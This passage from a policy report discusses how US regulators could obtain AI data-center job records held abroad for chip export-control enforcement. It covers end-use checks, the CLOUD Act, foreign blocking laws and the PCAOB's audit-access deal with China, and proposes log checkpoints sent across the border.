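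An operator can still break its promise, but doing so could be expensive. The Mondaq advisory puts the civil penalty for an export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 5,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, the penalty could be $300 million. The host government could also forbid disclosure, so the exporter should get that government's written consent before shipping.

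### Visits, court orders and treaties

Without a prior promise about records, US officials could ask for an *end-use check*, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as agreed. US export law is the legal basis for these checks, but US officials need the host government's permission to inspect a building abroad. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding.

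Since October 2022, if a host government's delays keep BIS from completing a check within 60 days of asking, BIS starts putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts off supply. In December 2022, BIS took about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after China allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it couldn't check them. Permission to count chips may not include the right to read job logs, so the agreement with the host government should cover both.

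The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities seek records through a US parent company. It requires providers of communications or computing services under US jurisdiction to produce customer records they control, including those stored abroad. Congress passed it during a dispute that began in December 2013, when investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft won in an appeals court in 2016, and the case was before the Supreme Court when the new law settled whether such warrants covered data stored abroad.

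Officials still need legal process. A subpoena can get a customer's name, connection times and means of payment, but accelerator counts and restart times generally take a court order in a criminal investigation. The provider can ask the court to cancel the order. The Act gives it a specific ground if the customer is foreign and disclosure could break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement, such as Britain or Australia. For other countries, judges weigh the conflict case by case and may still enforce the demand. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that withheld records kept in China.

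None of this helps with the Malaysian operator if it has no US parent and does no business in the United States. The regulator could instead ask a Malaysian counterpart to collect the record and pass it on. Securities regulators do this routinely, and more than 120 have signed a common memorandum since 2002. These agreements usually aren't binding, so either regulator can decline a request. Malaysia would also need a regulator with power over job records. Its planned data center law could create one.

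The Malaysian authorities would probably want to see the American evidence first. In November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips and that "we cannot simply accuse," according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

Mutual legal assistance is the slowest route. Under a treaty, the Justice Department sends a request to the Malaysian authorities, who obtain the records under their own law and send them to the department. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Malaysia could refuse if the conduct wasn't a crime there, and it probably wouldn't be if the developer's only offense was training without a US license.

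The operator could also delete evidence during a ten-month wait. If the regulator discovered the job nine months after it ended, the request would take until month 19, but the operator may delete one-second accelerator readings after 18 months. The regulator should therefore ask Malaysia to have the records preserved before preparing the full request.

### Laws that block disclosure

If the site were in Germany or China instead of Malaysia, the operator might break local law by obeying an American order. Three provisions matter most:

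| Provision | Data covered | When the operator may disclose | Effect on job records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | A foreign order counts only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty; the GDPR's other grounds for transfer remain available | Covers names in access logs, but not a company's accelerator-hours |
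| Article 32 of the EU Data Act | Nonpersonal data that cloud providers hold in the EU | Under an international agreement, or if the foreign system requires specific, proportionate orders and lets a court review objections and weigh EU interests | Might allow an order for one suspicious job, but probably not a standing demand for every job |
| Article 36 of China's Data Security Law | Any data stored in China | Only after Chinese authorities approve disclosure to a foreign court or law enforcement body | Covers every record |

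A regulator has some options under the two EU provisions. It could avoid most of the GDPR problem by asking for a job's accelerators, hours and restart times without the engineers' names. Under Article 32, the operator may release only what the order requires and generally has to tell the customer first, though it can delay the notice to protect a law enforcement investigation.

China's law leaves almost no room to disclose records without official approval, because it covers all data. An operator that discloses without approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license in serious cases. A US court can still fine the operator, as happened to the three banks, but adding penalties may not produce the records.

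### How US inspectors got China's audit papers

The United States spent many years trying to get another kind of record out of China, the *work papers* that show what an auditor checked and found. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, reviews these papers when it inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including auditors abroad.

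Other countries had similar secrecy laws, and the PCAOB reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. Chinese officials, concerned about state secrets, insisted on reviewing the papers before the inspectors did (Flook, 2021, *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*). That condition would have let them remove the pages an inspector needed.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the SEC to ban US trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found for three consecutive years that a foreign government was blocking its inspections of the company's auditor. The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. According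 to the PCAOB, the 15 auditors there with US-listed clients had signed reports for 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

China gave way within nine months. Orrick (2022) dates the change to April 2022, when China's securities regulator softened its position, and the two sides signed an agreement on 26 August. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the three conditions the board had insisted on:

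- It alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect.
- Its inspectors would see complete work papers and keep whatever they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose eight audits, including types that China had previously refused to open, such as audits of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. In December 2022 the board withdrew its finding. An agreement on data center records could copy the three conditions and the trial almost unchanged.

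The first inspection reports, in May 2023, described deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. That November the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. The largest previous penalty against a China-based firm had been $50,000. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023) says that more than 1,000 people at PwC Hong Kong had improperly shared answers to training tests, and that the two PwC cases came directly from the 2022 inspections.

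Inspections continue, but some US officials doubt that China is fully complying. In September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said that inspectors had reported critical findings at every firm inspected in China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, *Financial Statement Auditors*). He added that about 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States that year, most of them with auditors outside China, and that the board would look closely at this. In February 2026 SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said that new board members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

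In October 2026 the new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board. The board's website listed no finding of obstruction in effect in December 2025, and the inspections in Shanghai suggest that access has continued.

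### Would a threat to chip supply work as well?

The delisting threat had two advantages. Congress had left officials little discretion, so everyone could work out when the trading ban would arrive. The ban would also have hurt many large companies that Beijing wanted to protect. In December 2022, Congress strengthened the threat by shortening the period before a ban from three years to two.

China also limited what it gave up. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure put some of the most sensitive audit papers out of reach of future inspections. An operator facing a record-keeping duty might similarly move its most sensitive jobs to a site without American chips.

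Chip supply gives Washington comparable leverage over Malaysia. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and has approved 117 projects. Johari has told operators not to operate in Malaysia unless they are prepared to follow US rules. The Gulf states' plans also depend on American chips. The threat of withholding chips is much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds its best ones and Chinese companies can buy from Huawei.

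Even in Malaysia, the threat of a cutoff is weaker once the chips arrive. A delisted company loses its US market at once, whereas a data center that is cut off keeps the chips it already has. If the example facility replaced a fifth of its accelerators each year, it would still have 80,000 of them a year after the cutoff. Suppliers could add pressure by withholding repairs and software updates, but this would give buyers another reason to choose Chinese chips next time.

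A chip cutoff is also less certain than delisting was. In the November rule, BIS says it will "consider a range of consequences" for countries that tolerate evasion, so it could choose none. US chip policy has changed several times since January 2025, and a host government might therefore expect to avoid a cutoff by bargaining. The threat would be more credible if a statute stopped new shipments to any site that withheld records for 120 days, the total of the two periods for end-use checks.

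### Checkpoints that cross the border

When the records can't leave the country, the operator could still send checkpoints of its log abroad. Suppose the Malaysian site had sent one every minute to a witness in the United States since it opened. Even if a legal assistance request took ten months, the operator couldn't use the delay to rewrite the third job's record unnoticed. When the record arrived, the regulator could check it against a checkpoint from the week the job ran. An inspector allowed to read the records on site but not copy them could make the same check there.

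Because a checkpoint reveals no names or jobs, the two EU provisions would probably not prevent an operator from sending it. Chinese law is less clear because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. Read literally, that definition includes the hash in a checkpoint. The operator could ask for one approval covering all its checkpoints, or publish them in a newspaper instead of sending them to a foreign official.

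Checkpoints can't make anyone hand over a record. If Malaysia refused every request, the US regulator would know how many entries the log contained, but not whether any described the third job. Checkpoints also can't restore a destroyed log, so the operator should leave a company inside Malaysia with the encrypted second copy proposed earlier.

The operator could also send a commitment to the job's total, as described in the previous section. That would help only if the developer admitted the Malaysian job was its own. If the developer had rented through the Singapore company to hide the connection, the regulator would still need the restart times.
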